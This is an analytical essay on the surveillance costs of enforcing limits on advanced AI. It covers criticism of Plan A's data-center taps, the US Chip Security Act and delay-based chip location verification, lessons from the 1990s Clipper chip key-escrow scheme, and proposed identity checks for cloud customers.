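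*Is it Actually a Deal?* makes two complaints about surveillance. The first is that the taps would make it technically trivial for a government to read almost anything that people ask an AI or that an AI tells them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the whole economy to depend on AI, so this would include a firm's business plans and a candidate's campaign strategy. The essay compares it to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer. A tap that released only fingerprints would reveal far less, but a government that controlled the building could replace it with the more revealing kind.

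The essay also criticizes the privacy promise as "detachable". The plan uses an elaborate system of threats to keep either country from abandoning the deal, but the essay finds no comparable mechanism for enforcing zero data retention. Both countries could drop the promise and the rest of the deal would work as before.

The two governments would have much less reason to enforce the plan's privacy protections than its ban on training, which is a serious weakness. If China secretly trained a forbidden model, the United States would be in danger and would have every reason to retaliate. If China read its own citizens' requests, the United States would lose nothing, and it might like to do the same at home. A reader who commented on the essay argued more generally that for any plan that spreads power widely, the people in charge will always prefer an otherwise identical plan that leaves the power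 with them. The reader is right that China would have no obvious reason to insist on the version with privacy, but "always" seems too strong, since legislatures and courts sometimes restrain governments.

Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who once worked for the British government, reached a similar conclusion. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project's reply, quotes his criticism at length. He considers the verification regime "basically designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". In his view, the group worries about companies gaining too much power but gives the state the structures it would need for repression, although states have more often been responsible for past horrors. He does not find the group's appendix on abuse persuasive. He also mocks a suggestion that courts might serve as a "backstop" when a regulator does a bad job,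 because judicial review already exists. The suggestion is sensible, if not new, but it would help an American company more than a Chinese dissident.

### The defense

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander responds to talk of a "global panopticon" by arguing that governments already regulate other products this way. He compares Plan A with the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that sell them must register and submit to inspections. Pharmacists enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but hardly anyone would call it a dystopia. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for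 regulatory annoyance and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

This is convincing for chip registration. The medicine rules are more intrusive in one respect, because they record individual patients, while most buyers of AI chips are companies. A $40,000 chip is also easier to track than a pill.

The comparison is much weaker for the taps. A pharmacy's records might show that a patient bought thirty Xanax tablets in May, but not what she told her doctor about her marriage, which is the sort of thing people also tell chatbots. Alexander does not mention the taps in his own list of the plan's rules. He writes only that data centers that train AI must be able to prove they are running the code they claim to run. He has therefore defended the part of Plan A that resembles ordinary regulation, and the essay's objection is mainly to the rest.

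Alexander's second argument does address content. Companies already monitor conversations with chatbots, and he says the only way to end this kind of monitoring is to adopt Plan A, with its zero data retention. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. The case shows that users have less privacy than many suppose. But zero data retention is the promise governments could most easily drop. In the same post, Alexander admits that a less idealistic government might ban open-weight models and leave out the measures that spread power, and such a government could leave out the privacy rules too.

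The AI Futures Project makes a related argument about the state in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. The group says the taps alarm Krier even though the government could already look inside the data centers if it chose to. It adds that the president could take over an AI company under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, or block the company's products with export controls. The group also accuses Krier of mischaracterizing the plan. A commenter on the response objected, rightly it seems, that whether existing powers make new ones harmless is a disagreement about policy rather than a mischaracterization.

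Krier has the better argument in this disagreement, at least where the content of conversations is concerned. A reader of *Is it Actually a Deal?* pointed out that the American government can currently compel a company to hand over recorded conversations that it has good reason to suspect contain evidence of a crime. To get any others, it would have to lie to the company about its reasons. A tap that delivered readable data would bypass the company and its lawyers, leaving them no chance to refuse. Chinese access would be an even bigger change for American users, since Beijing has no comparable power over American AI companies today.

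The group regards foreign access as an advantage. It says the taps are meant to let the public and other governments see what the American government can already see, so that no one can use AI in secret to take control. This is a good argument for sharing the code that trains AI systems. If a company were training its model to favor the president, outside experts who could read the code might notice. But they could not learn from the code whether an intelligence agency was reading people's requests, so this openness would do little to reveal what officials do with the taps.

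Competition between AI companies might provide some privacy protection. The project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. A reader of the essay suggested that, since published research would give all of them similar models, they would compete on privacy instead. European governments that wanted to use the same AI for state secrets would also want proof that no other government was listening, and private customers might benefit too. This is plausible for Europeans, but Americans might find it harder to benefit because, as Alexander notes, foreign companies generally comply when Washington tells them to block American users. Americans could still avoid the block by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

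A Plan A author conceded, in reply to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, that the plan "would still work OK" with a much larger share of zero data retention and without the ban on open-weight models. If so, the deal doesn't need most of the loss of privacy, and the low caps on zero data retention are hard to justify. In the same discussion, an author accepted that without the ban terrorists would probably use open models to engineer pandemics eventually, and hoped that better defenses would prevent the worst. Raising the caps looks less dangerous than lifting the ban. Another participant proposed that software could flag hazardous requests, warn the user that the company would keep them, and delete them if they turned out to be harmless. Most people would then keep their privacy even when they used a strong model, although the software would have to examine every request.

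To make the promise harder to break, the governments would have to build the limit into the equipment, so that reading people's requests would require visibly altering the taps, or give someone outside the governments the right to inspect for abuse. Raising the cap would not make the promise harder to break.

Finally, the author argued that surveillance would be worse without Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would control the most advanced AI and the public would know less about it. That may be true, but a government could install the taps without any of the planned safeguards. The author made an exception for Plan S, the group's name for a much longer stop, which could "seriously claim to be less scary" for surveillance, presumably because people would entrust less of their lives to AI and officials would have less to tap.

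## Tracking where AI chips are: the US Chip Security Act

MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both need governments to know where the world's AI chips are. No government has tracked chips on that scale, but the US Congress is close to requiring tracking for chips that leave the country. The Chip Security Act would require every advanced AI chip sold abroad to have some mechanism for detecting smuggling. The bill is an export control meant to keep American chips out of China and certain other countries, and it would not stop anyone from training a model. It is still the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, because a government enforcing a ban would want much of the same information.

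A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Export rules already barred companies from selling the best AI chips to China, but smugglers were getting around them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion in Nvidia chips into China over three months. Typically, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026 the company was calling the diversion insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

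The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defense bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader whose consent the negotiators needed, and he gave it on December 3, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but the negotiators had not yet released the final text and both houses still had to vote on it.

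People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bill had changed very little. The best guide to its contents is therefore a full version that its sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered in June as an amendment to a defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

### What exporters would have to do

Under the June amendment, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year to issue rules. The rules would require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The amendment lists these options:

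- Auditors could visit the approved site periodically and count the chips.
- An American company, or another company that the Secretary considers reliable, could periodically certify that it can account for all its chips.
- The chip could reply to signals from a trusted server, which would show roughly where it is.
- The Secretary could accept any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

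The Secretary would choose among these methods and could vary the requirements by region and company. A large American cloud company with a site in Germany might only have to sign a statement, while a local company in Malaysia might have to run tracking software. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the bill is too weak, partly because it describes inspections only as "periodic". Unless the visits were random or made at very short notice, a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that the 2025 version gave the government 180 days, rather than a year, to impose the mechanisms.

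The signal from the chip is probably the least intrusive of the listed methods. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate it "not invasive" and on-site inspections "invasive". In their proposed inspections, the company would first upload its inventory, shipping logs, a map of its server racks, and the names and credentials of the staff who would accompany the inspectors. The inspectors would photograph the equipment and add the photos to a database run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

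Inspections can also fail. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the men showed inspectors dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the credentials of everyone they meet. These precautions are reasonable, but each fraud gives inspectors a reason to collect more information about employees.

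### How a reply reveals a chip's location

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. In delay-based location verification, a "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the signature in advance. A chip with a different key cannot produce the same signature.

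Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out China but would not show whether the chip was in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. Measurements from several servers would narrow the chip's location to the area within range of all of them.

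A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, since a chip in the next building can also reply slowly if the network is congested. GPS would be more precise, but it is easier to fake, and its signals often cannot get through a data center's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The delay method is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run.

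A smuggler could make a distant chip seem close by sending its replies over a fast private cable. This would work best against a system that assumed ordinary internet delays, since even a private fiber cannot carry a signal faster than light travels in glass. A smuggler could also take over a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many servers near countries where smugglers operate and registering each chip at a particular address. But the method works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network. Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, when the only sign would be that a chip had failed to report, so officials would still need shipping documents, customs checks and informants.

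A successful reply shows which country or region the chip is in and that it was switched on, but not what it is computing. Location is enough for export control, which restricts the countries chips can go to, but a developer could carry out a forbidden training run in Virginia without the location checks revealing it.

Governments enforcing a ban could use the signals to notice when a chip left a registered data center, but they would need much more precise measurements. Each tenth of a millisecond in the round trip corresponds to 10 kilometers, so telling buildings apart would probably require a trusted server at or near every site. Scher and Thiergart call the technique "relatively low precision".

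### Locating, monitoring and disabling

People arguing about chip tracking often confuse knowing where a chip is with knowing how its owner uses it or being able to switch it off. The June amendment treats these powers very differently.

| Power | What it gives the government | What the amendment does |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | The country or region where a chip is | Requires a way to detect diversion, which may be a signal from the chip |
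| Monitoring use | Information about what a chip computes and for whom | Does not require reports on computations; allows a record of end users; orders a study of ways to prevent unauthorized use |
| Disabling | The ability to stop a chip from working | Does not direct the Secretary to require it, but does not clearly forbid it |

The amendment would let the government learn a good deal about chip owners, although it doesn't require information about what the chips compute. Commerce could keep a record of every exported chip's location and current end user, and could compel anyone who designs, sells, guards or ships the chips to supply that information. Within two years, the department would have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", and it could later require them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think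 tank CSIS, interprets the 2025 draft as leaving telemetry (automatic reports from the chip) to a later study.

Officials will face pressure to track more than location, because a Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia does not need to smuggle them. Eastland reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step toward blocking Chinese companies from renting clusters that could train advanced models. To enforce such a rule, officials need to know who the customers are, which they could not learn from even a perfectly accurate location system.

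The amendment provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a permitted area. CSIS reads the 2025 draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. The 2026 wording looks weaker, because it does not forbid the Secretary to require such features. The amendment also preserves the department's other export-control powers. A court might still take the clause as evidence that Congress did not want kill switches.

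Before the bill's introduction, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The amendment contains only the tracking rules. Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify its license before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

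Going from locating a chip to disabling it would not be a large technical step. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could determine their own location and restrict themselves in a forbidden area. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes hardware that would build enforcement into the system, whereas ordinary signal-based schemes only report whether a chip is in the right region.

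That division of labor slows enforcement but protects owners. If a reading looks wrong, an official has to decide how to respond, and the owner has a chance to explain. An automatic lock, by contrast, might shut down a hospital's computer because of a network fault.

### Whether it would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Foster, asked about his account.

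Nvidia's products support Foster's version. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialize in AI to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Commerce Department auditors will be able to check the chips' identities and locations. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

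Calling the technology infeasible is therefore hard to defend, but calling it untested is partly right. Reporting the location of 100,000 chips whose owners cooperate is much easier than catching a government that wants to hide its chips, and 100,000 is only the low end of MIRI's estimate of the number already smuggled into China. Trade associations have also argued that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale" before it becomes mandatory. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can test the technology at that scale without deploying it. A compromise would be to start with a few high-risk countries and publish the error rate, including how often honest owners fail the check. The amendment would allow this because requirements may vary by region.

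Fleet Intelligence is also a small example of mission creep. Within a year, an optional tool for managing chips became a condition of business for some customers and a source of evidence for government auditors. The announced audits cover identity and location, but the software also handles performance data, which could show how hard a customer's chips were working. The bill's simplest option, a signed reply to a landmark server, would not reveal how heavily the chips were used.

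Uncertainty about what else tracking software might do has already caused trouble for Nvidia in China. In July 2025 the country's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking and claims that Nvidia could locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and compared such features to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme to give the government access to encrypted calls. Unless independent experts can inspect the software, customers have little reason to trust a promise that it only reports location.

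### Who would hold the records

The people and companies on record would mostly be foreign. The amendment places no requirements on chips inside the United States, so an American company could keep a hundred thousand of them in Texas without reporting anything under it. A ban on advanced AI could not work with that gap. For now, the American government would be tracking other countries' computing power with little effect on its own citizens, which may partly explain why the bill has met so little opposition in Congress.

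The amendment asks Commerce to clarify how the rules would apply in countries with data privacy laws, and to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger mechanisms. It sets no date for deleting the records and does not say which other agencies may use them. It also adopts the procedures of the existing export-control law, which protects much of what companies submit from public disclosure but exempts most decisions from the court review that regulators ordinarily face. An owner such as a university in Kuala Lumpur would therefore have trouble challenging a mechanism it thought unreasonable.

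Supporters of international AI agreements are already interested in the records. Rehman wants the government to be required to keep them, partly because they could help verify a treaty later. Avellar and Grunewald see export control as a chance to test methods that could support broader agreements. Using the records to enforce a ban would be mission creep, even though the advocates have been open about it. A company might accept tracking as a way to stop smuggling, then find officials using the same records to decide who may train AI. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a new vote before anyone uses the records for another purpose.

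The tracking itself would be relatively easy to undo. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require any location system that needs physical changes to the chip, so the government would probably rely on software, which a later update could remove. But an update could also add new functions, and removing the software would not delete records officials had already collected.

### When the chip belongs to a person

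The amendment covers only products designed or marketed for data centers. Gaming cards would be exempt, even if their owners trained models on them. But the amendment applies regardless of who owns the product, so a three-person laboratory in Toronto that imported two data-center chips for a workstation would be covered, as a cloud company would.

Tracking would reveal more about the people in that laboratory than about the employees of a cloud company. A rack stays in one building and runs day and night. A workstation may be on only when its owner is working, so frequent signals would show her hours, and they would also show if she took the machine to a new job in Berlin. Replies sent over the internet also normally carry a network address. A data center's address identifies a company, but an internet provider can match a home connection's address to a household. Even if the delay might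 place her only within several hundred kilometers, the government could learn her street from the network address and the registration record.

The alternatives to a signal are also worse for small owners. A large company could ask to certify its own chips, but a new laboratory might struggle to persuade the Secretary that it was reliable. Inspecting a home workstation would bring an auditor into someone's house. Avellar and Grunewald also propose ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours for officials to check. They argue that this would hardly disturb a data center, which replaces broken chips anyway, and suggest lending out spares. Someone with only one chip would have to stop work until the spare arrived.

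False alarms would be more common too. A data center has engineers who can repair a failed connection, but a doctor who trains a model on patients' records might keep her workstation offline on purpose. Its chip would never reply to location checks, and Commerce could require a report that its location was unconfirmed. She would then have to connect the machine, accept an inspection or explain to a foreign government why she wanted it offline.

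## The Clipper chip: government access built into hardware

The Clipper chip was a telephone encryption chip designed by the American government. It scrambled calls to protect them from eavesdroppers, but it also gave officials with a warrant a way to unscramble them. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced it on April 16, 1993, as part of a voluntary program, and the government gave up on the idea within about five years. Nvidia brought up Clipper in 2025 when it denied that its own chips had backdoors. Some plans for enforcing a ban on advanced AI would also build functions into chips for officials to use, so the reasons Clipper failed may apply to them too.

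### How key escrow worked

Encryption depends on a key, a secret number that scrambles a message and lets the recipient unscramble it. In key escrow, someone else holds a copy of the key and releases it only on certain conditions. For Clipper, the holders were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. The technical rules are in NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The system worked like this:

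1. Mykotronx, a company in California, programmed each chip with an identifying number and a secret key that no other chip had. Anyone who wanted to reconstruct the key needed two components, and each agency kept one of them.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call.
3. Each chip sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field" along with the call. The field contained the chip's number and the temporary key, which the chip had encrypted with its own secret key. A "family key" shared by many chips encrypted the whole field.
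4. Police who wanted to listen needed legal authority, normally a court order. They recorded the call, opened the field with the family key and read the chip's number.
5. They showed both agencies proof of their authority and received the two components. With these they rebuilt the chip's secret key, recovered the temporary key and decrypted the call.

Neither agency could listen on its own, and a thief would have had to steal from both. But a chip's secret key never changed, so anyone who had rebuilt it could decrypt all of the telephone's future calls and any past calls that had been recorded. When a commenter warned NIST about this, NIST replied that procedures for controlling the key were outside the scope of the standard and that later chips could include technical controls. Nothing in the chip would have stopped the police from listening after a judge's thirty-day wiretap authorization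 expired.

NIST also made a change that helped the police. The final standard required both directions of a call to use the same key. With different keys, officers might have needed court orders against both people to hear the whole conversation. An ordinary wiretap already picks up both voices, so the police gained no new ability, but callers lost a protection that the new technology could have given them.

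The encryption method was classified because, NIST explained, publishing it would let companies build devices that used it without the escrow. The government let a few outside experts examine the method, and they found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut, but other outside researchers could not check their finding.

### The case for lawful access

Police with a court order had long been able to listen to a suspect's calls, and cheap encryption threatened to end that. The White House said Clipper would give police "no new authorities". The chip would also give the public stronger encryption than the existing federal standard, so most users would be safer from ordinary eavesdroppers. In a Department of Justice (1994) press release announcing the escrow agencies, Attorney General Janet Reno said the system struck "an excellent balance" between privacy and the protection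 of society.

This is a reasonable argument, and officials still make it. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained that encrypted phones from Apple and Google would let people "place themselves beyond the law" (quoted in Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). Clipper was also narrower than many later surveillance programs, because officials needed a particular suspect before they could ask for a key.

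It is less clear that the police needed Clipper at the time. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who led the outside review of the chip and defended it in public, later told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto". They interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. NIST hoped that Clipper would become cheap and common, which might at least have helped the police catch careless criminals.

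To catch people careful enough to avoid Clipper, the government would have had to ban other encryption. The White House would not rule out a ban in 1993, but by February 1994 it had said it would not propose new laws to limit encryption. According to Jarvis and Martin, the FBI argued in a classified 1992 report for prohibiting encryption that police could not read. *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, by EPIC, a privacy group that obtained some of the FBI's files, reports that the bureau believed Clipper-type encryption had to be mandatory. Critics therefore had good reason to worry that the voluntary program was a first step toward a mandatory one.

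### Why it failed

NIST received 320 comments on its proposal, only two of them favorable, according to Kehl and colleagues. The comments were not a representative sample, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them. A Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans is better evidence. According to an email from McCandlish (1994) to colleagues at the foundation, two-thirds of respondents said the privacy of phone calls mattered more than the ability of police to tap them, and 80% opposed Clipper after hearing what it was. The administration had adopted the standard a month earlier, despite the critical comments.

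There was little demand for the Clipper chip outside the government. AT&T agreed to put it in an encrypted telephone, and the Justice Department planned to order several thousand of the devices. A programmed chip cost about $30, according to The Register, but the escrow system cost an estimated $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. If, for example, ten thousand of the telephones had been in use, running the system would have cost $1,600 a year per telephone.

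Customers had many alternatives to the Clipper chip. Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991, had spread around the world over the internet, although most people found it too hard to use. In 1993, a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. A foreign customer, such as a German bank, had no obvious reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held in Washington when it could buy one without that arrangement.

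In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the access field was so poorly protected that users could keep the encryption and block government access.

The government then tried to save escrow without Clipper. It proposed that private companies hold the keys, renamed the idea "key recovery" and offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they promised to build it in. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop such products, though it is unclear how many meant to sell any. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse escrow in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. The United States dropped the policy around the same time and in 1999 lifted almost all its limits on exporting consumer encryption. NIST did not withdraw its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) until October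 2015.

Researchers disagree about why the Clipper initiative failed. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the original chip. Jarvis and Martin think the technology industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive, and point out that the escrow policy outlasted Blaze's finding by about three years. Both could be right, since Blaze discredited a particular chip and industry defeated the wider policy. Jarvis and Martin draw on eleven people's memories of events about 25 years earlier, which are not strong evidence, but the eleven include senior officials who supported escrow, and only one dismissed industry's influence.

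Stewart Baker, the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA) when Clipper came out, told Jarvis and Martin that privacy groups are formidable when Silicon Valley is on their side but much less so otherwise. He also thought that nobody had looked closely at industry's claim about foreign customers. Perhaps each country could have held the keys to the telephones sold there. But he said, roughly, that nobody relies on the NSA for market studies, and the companies did not want to try.

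### A target for everyone else

The best-known technical criticism came from eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) concluded that any system guaranteeing government access would need a path to the content that the user could neither control nor see, and a secret that someone had to protect for years. They took no position on whether governments should have that access.

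Secret access removes a safeguard because users, who have the strongest reason to look for misuse of their keys, can't detect it. Storing everyone's keys for a long time also attracts thieves, since an attack too expensive to mount for one person's messages may be worthwhile if it opens the whole database. Corrupt or blackmailed employees could misuse the database without breaking in. Splitting each key between two holders helps, but it costs more, and someone must still combine the parts to use the key.

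Key holders would also have to answer requests within two hours, day or night, under American rules at the time. More than 17,000 police agencies in the country might have sent requests, and a clerk rushing to check a court order from an unfamiliar sheriff's office would sometimes make mistakes. Without escrow, telephones can destroy the key as soon as a call ends, so nobody can steal it afterward.

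In 2015, all eleven published *Keys Under Doormats* with four new co-authors. The paper argued that government access would do more damage than it would have done in the 1990s, because people and companies now depended far more on the internet. Clipper was never a real test of the objection, since so few people used the chip that attackers had little reason to steal from its key databases. Two break-ins at telephone companies are closer to a test, although they involved wiretapping equipment rather than escrowed keys.

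In 2004 and early 2005, intruders tapped about a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including those of Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several ministers. The network's switches contained software that would let the police listen to calls. Vodafone was not using it and had not bought the companion product for ordering and recording wiretaps. The intruders secretly turned the software on and sent copies of the calls to their own phones.

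The Athens case fits the objection closely. Unknown spies exploited a function meant for the police, which was vulnerable even though it had not been in use. A defender of lawful access could reply that the missing product might have revealed the taps, because it would have given Vodafone a record of legal taps to check against. That is a fair point, though the intruders had also worked to hide their changes.

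The Salt Typhoon case is less clear. In 2024 American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for China, had broken into several large telephone and internet companies. That November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. If that information showed whom the FBI was investigating, China could learn which of its spies were in danger. A law passed in 1994 requires American telephone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps.

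But the official statement does not show that the hackers got in through the wiretapping systems. Telephone companies also keep call records for their own purposes, so the hackers could have stolen much of the data even if the networks had not been built to allow police wiretaps. The Salt Typhoon hack is good evidence that information about lawful surveillance attracts foreign spies, but weaker evidence that lawful access made the networks easier to enter.

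Neither case proves that every form of access is too dangerous. An agency might keep escrowed keys on machines that are never online, but software in a working telephone switch can't be kept offline. Governments have also accepted some risk in exchange for wiretaps. Jarvis and Martin argue that policymakers in the 1990s considered whether the extra weakness was worth accepting more than whether it existed. Whether the weakness is worth accepting seems the right question for AI chips too, and the answer depends on what a thief could do with the access.

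### Nvidia's comparison

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made the comparison with Clipper in a blog post in August 2025, shortly after the Chinese regulator's summons, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that the company's chips are in MRI scanners and air-traffic radar, and calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's obvious interest in reassuring foreign customers does not make the argument wrong.

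The Clipper flaw that made headlines let users escape the government's control. The post gets some of this history wrong, or at least leaves out the most useful part, when it says that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with Clipper's software. Users escaping control is a more serious problem for anyone enforcing a ban, because the people a government most wants to control have the strongest reasons to defeat whatever it puts in their chips. NIST cited an estimate that a specialized laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse engineer one of the Clipper chips. A state with a secret AI project could spend far more.

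The comparison with Clipper is strong for remote shutdown, where a theft could do even more damage. A thief with the key to a Clipper chip could have listened to one telephone, but one with the authority to send a shutdown command might stop every chip that obeys it. Under Plan A's system of mutual shutdown, this could mean most of a country's AI industry. Nvidia objects particularly to switches that work without the owner's knowledge, but a stolen command would do as much harm if Congress had required the switch openly. Shutdown has one advantage over eavesdropping, because the victims would notice and could complain. A hospital would know within minutes that its computers had stopped, whereas Clipper's users would never have learned that someone was listening.

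Letting inspectors read whatever an AI chip was computing would be the closest match to Clipper. The chip's owner would again have to trust that nobody else had found the way in. A breach would also expose more people. Each Clipper chip protected the calls of one telephone, but a chip in a data center may process requests from thousands of people in a day, and someone who stole a single key could read them all.

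The Clipper chip is a weak comparison for a location signal that carries no content. The key that identifies the chip never leaves it, so no agency needs to store a copy that could be stolen. Someone who broke into the servers would learn roughly where the chips were, which might help thieves or a foreign air force target them but would not reveal anyone's conversations. In its post, Nvidia doesn't directly address location checks, and it approves of optional software that customers control. The company has since made its own location software compulsory for some foreign customers, so it evidently considers location checks different from Clipper-style access.

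That difference would disappear if a chip locked itself whenever it failed to confirm its location. An attacker could then disable the chip by blocking its replies, without stealing a key.

### Would buyers reject it again?

Clipper's opponents could buy another telephone or download PGP, but AI chips are harder to replace because software can't substitute for them. Only a few companies design good ones, and most of those companies depend on TSMC's factories. A cloud company in Malaysia that objected to a chip with a government lock would have to use a weaker chip or do without. Some customers would probably buy the locked chip despite their objections.

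The manufacturers might still resist. In the 1990s Microsoft led the lobbying, and Bruce McConnell, who helped run the Clinton administration's encryption policy, recalled that officials were more receptive to arguments about American industry than about privacy. Nvidia can argue that a chip lock would hurt its foreign sales, and China's suspicion of its H20 chip suggests that it could. A lock could also strengthen foreign competitors over time. In 1998 an advisory committee to the president found that American limits on encryption exports had helped companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. Huawei might benefit in the same way, though probably more slowly, because building a chip factory takes much longer than writing an encryption program.

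An international ban would weaken this resistance further. The United States never persuaded enough other governments to adopt escrow, so American companies could warn that customers would switch to foreign rivals. If the United States and China both required the same lock, customers would have few if any rivals to switch to. Nvidia would have less reason to fight the requirement, and privacy groups might lose the ally that, in Baker's view, made them formidable. Those groups would need to get limits on shutdown and on access to content into the treaty, because they could not count on buyers to reject the chips.

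## Identity checks for renting computing power

Chip tracking would not expose a developer who trained a large model on rented chips, because the chips would be where their owner had registered them. Renting is also much cheaper than buying for a single project. By MIRI's assumptions, a thousand H100s would reach its treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Renting them for that time would cost about $560,000, assuming $2 an hour per chip, while buying them would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices.

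The obvious remedy is to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks must. In 2024 the American government proposed requiring this for every foreign customer, and in November 2026 it adopted a rule aimed at the largest ones. A ban on advanced AI would need something similar, though neither measure was meant to enforce one.

### The 2024 proposal

The draft rule appeared in January 2024 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It covered any rented processing, storage or networking on which customers could run their own software, so a cheap server for a personal website counted as well as a cluster of AI chips. Free trials counted too. Before opening an account, the provider would have to obtain:

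- the customer's name, address and the places from which she would use the service;
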